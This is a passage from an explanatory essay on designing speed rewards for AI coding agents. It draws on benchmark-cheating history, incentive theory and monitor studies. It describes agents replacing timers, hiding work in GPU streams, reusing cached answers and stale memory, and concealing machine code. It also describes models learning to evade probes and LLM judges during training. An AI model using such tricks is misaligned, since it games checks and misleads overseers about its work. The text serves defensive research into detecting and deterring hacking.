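Repeated runs don't help against a trick that makes every run faster, and they multiply the machine time. Lin and colleagues run each GPU program ten times to warm up, then time 50 runs, and repeat the whole process three times. This is practical because most of their programs finish in a fraction of a second, but a test that takes an hour would need a method that uses less machine time.

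### Bar what earlier runs left behind

Rule 2.2.1 of SPEC CPU 2026 forbids testers from using the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines in compiler settings. Rule 3.8 bars systems that learn while a program runs from carrying anything about that program into the next run. SPEC explains that its inputs never change, so in the extreme case a system could recognise the program and its inputs and reduce the run to a print statement.

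For a speed reward, the scoring program should run every submission in a fresh process with cleared caches and no access to earlier results. It should also clear GPU memory, because if it calculates the correct answer first, that answer may remain there. A submission that requests a block of memory and never writes to it may then receive the old answer and pass the check. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that improve GPU programs over many rounds, lists this among the tricks its safeguards have to stop.

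SPEC allows a processor to retain general state, such as that of the circuits that predict which way a program will branch, as long as it isn't tied to one program. The same distinction would suit agents that keep notes between tasks. An agent could keep a note that a certain compiler handles short loops badly, which is ordinary experience, but not a note that the timer in task 14 uses the same input 50 times, which is the kind of information rule 3.8 excludes.

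Isolation can't remove what an agent has written into its code, or what a model learned about the test during training. It also slows down honest programs that benefit from a warm cache. Lin and colleagues went further and banned streams, which let a GPU work on several jobs at once, because agents used them to hide work from the timer. They accept that some legitimate programs may now run slower than the baseline those programs have to beat.

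### Require disclosure of the method

SPEC requires testers to describe their methods in enough detail for a knowledgeable user to reproduce the result. For an AI agent, the useful disclosure is the source code it writes. Some agents avoided this disclosure by storing ready-made machine code as a long text string and loading it when the program ran, so reviewers had no readable source for that code.

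*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes an automatic check that inspects each program before it is compiled. The check rejects any program that alters the timing functions, the reference code or the evaluation code, and a rejected program can never become the best attempt. The developers also tell their agents not to cheat, but they don't count the instruction as enforcement.

Inspection finds tricks that someone thought to look for, but finding new ones takes a human reader. Lin and colleagues have people review every program before it can become a new baseline. People can review a few hundred winners, but not every attempt in a training run. An agent's explanation of its method is much less useful to a reviewer than its code, because the explanation may be false and the reviewer may believe it.

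### Keep the clock out of reach

None of these six rules deals directly with an agent that attacks the timer. Of the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected, 40% did this: 134 replaced the timing functions and 100 moved work to a stream that the timer didn't record. SPEC makes testers use its own program to run and time the benchmarks, but didn't design that program to withstand attacks by the software it measures.

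The scoring program therefore has to treat the submitted code as hostile. *Multi-step SWE* runs that code under an account that can't write the reward or read the expected answers, and stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. It also checks that the function it timed is the one the finished library uses.

Another check is to compare a program's measured time with the least time the hardware would need. Lin and colleagues estimate this limit for each calculation on their GPU from the number of arithmetic operations, the amount of data and the chip's top speeds. For one of their problems the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. If a program seems to beat its limit, they inspect it for cheating and check their estimate. The estimate can be wrong because it ignores the values in the data, and a program may legitimately skip work when many of those values are zero.

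### How often must a check succeed?

Even if every check misses some cheating, gaming may still lose on average. Suppose an honest program would score 1, and gaming adds G to the score if it succeeds. The checker catches it with probability p, and the score then falls by L instead. The expected gain from gaming is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating has a positive expected gain only if p, the chance of detection, is below G / (G + L), where G is the gain if the cheating goes undetected and L is the loss if it is caught, both as fractions of the honest score. Nvidia's driver raised its 3DMark03 score by 24.1% in 2003, so G was 0.241. If Futuremark had cut the score to zero whenever it detected cheating, L would have been 1, and cheating would have been worthwhile on average only if the chance of detection was below 0.241 / 1.241, or about 19%.

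| Case | G | L | Detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's compiler on xalancbmk, if the gain was 9% | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |
| Nvidia on 3DMark03 | 0.241 | 1 | 19% |
| Huawei on 3DMark, at the largest gain | 0.47 | 1 | 32% |
| Nvidia, if the score is only corrected | 0.241 | 0 | 100% |
| Cached answers in *HPCAgent-Bench* | 264 | 1 | 99.6% |

If there is no penalty beyond publishing a corrected score, a vendor caught gaming a benchmark ends up no worse off than if it had been honest, apart from the bad press. Intel was in roughly this position in 1996, and so is an agent whose developers only discard its faked speedups.

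The last row comes from the program whose cached answers made it look about 265 times as fast as it really was. If a reward rises in proportion to measured speed, the reward for cheating can be so large that the risk of a zero score hardly deters it. Capping the reward solves most of this problem. Lin and colleagues give a program 0.5 for matching their baseline and 1 for reaching the hardware's limit. They chose this scale to show how much room for improvement remains, but it would also make a good reward. A program that matches the baseline could gain at most 0.5 by cheating and would lose 0.5 if caught, so catching cheats half the time would be enough to cancel the expected gain.

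Developers can also reduce G itself. When Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, a list of answers earned no reward, so the researchers needed no penalty. Fresh inputs likewise keep cached answers from earning a reward.

### What a speed reward leaves out

Deterrence addresses rule-breaking, but a reward that measures only part of the job can do harm even when nobody breaks a rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed this problem for employees and contractors in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

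A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how carefully he works. If she pays a bonus for punctuality, an extra hour spent on speed earns him money and an extra hour of care doesn't. If both are equally tiring, he will put all his effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the house is worthless without some care, and prove that the best bonus is then zero. They also assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks, so a fixed wage works better.

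Their other example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. The incentive can also lead to cheating. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students answers to a state test.

In programming, running time is much easier to measure than correctness on unusual inputs, maintainability, or features that no test covers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked only three row numbers in a list instead of all of them. It didn't touch the timer or look for a test, but its code was fast because it skipped checks that nobody was measuring.

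A developer can't just copy the fixed wage, because a model that gets no reward for speed won't learn to write faster code. But the theory suggests weaker measures, such as keeping the speed reward small compared with the reward for correctness, or capping it once the code is fast enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that restrictions can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure, which supports forbidding an agent to edit tests or remove features. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, one model could make the code faster, and another that isn't rewarded for speed could review it.

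*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI, where it argues the performance measure is unusually transparent. An employer may not know exactly what a bonus encourages, but an AI developer can read the scoring code and list what it ignores.

The comparison has limits. The theory is about how people divide their effort, and a model doesn't get tired, although it does work within limits on time and text. A model's willingness to do careful work without a bonus presumably comes from its earlier training, and further training on speed alone could gradually remove it.

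### Penalties that teach concealment

In the deterrence formula, the chance of detection is fixed, but during training it changes because the model adapts to whatever the detector misses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model got 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 if its code compiled. They penalised hacks using either a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity, or a judge, a larger language model that read its answers. In most runs, the model learned to hack anyway.

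They also simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. The simple arithmetic worked well there. With a penalty of 3 points, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and were wrongly penalised 10% of the time, so they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. Honest attempts earned more, and this detector suppressed hacking. But by the same arithmetic, hacking would earn more if honest attempts succeeded less than 20% of the time, so the detection rate needed also depends on how hard the honest work is.

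The real detectors did worse than simulated ones of equal or lower accuracy, because their mistakes followed a pattern that the model could learn. When the judge was used, 29% of the hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% when there was no detector. The share with labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains the failure. The probe failed because the model first found hacks that the probe already missed, and later the model's internal activity shifted, which lowered the probe's scores.

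A second judge may help less than expected. In one study of three training runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Two judges that each catch half of all hacks would together catch 75% if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 50% if they missed the same hacks.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Small, infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking. Larger ones did, but they also pushed the model towards evading the probe. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. This stopped the shift in internal activity, but the model still learned hacks that the probe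 missed. The formula predicts this, because when L is zero, nothing offsets the gain from an undetected hack.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a small model against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt in the background. Training against one overly generous checker lowered the true score in every repetition, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The introduction cites other research showing that a checker's error rate doesn't predict the damage the checker causes when its errors are systematic.

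Vendors changed their tricks after exposure, but they had to guess what reviewers would try next. A model in training gets feedback on every attempt, and without intending to deceive anyone, it can end up with hacks that look innocent.

Better detectors can still help a lot. On a biography-writing task, Wong and colleagues cut the rate of invented facts by 86 percentage points by using a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier problems. Similar changes removed nearly all the extra flattery that training had produced in a medical chatbot. Four judges were about equally accurate before the programming runs, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during them, so developers should measure a detector while the model is adapting to it. These experiments used one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, and none rewarded speed. Larger models' hacks may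 be harder to detect, and a speed reward also adds a timer that models could exploit.
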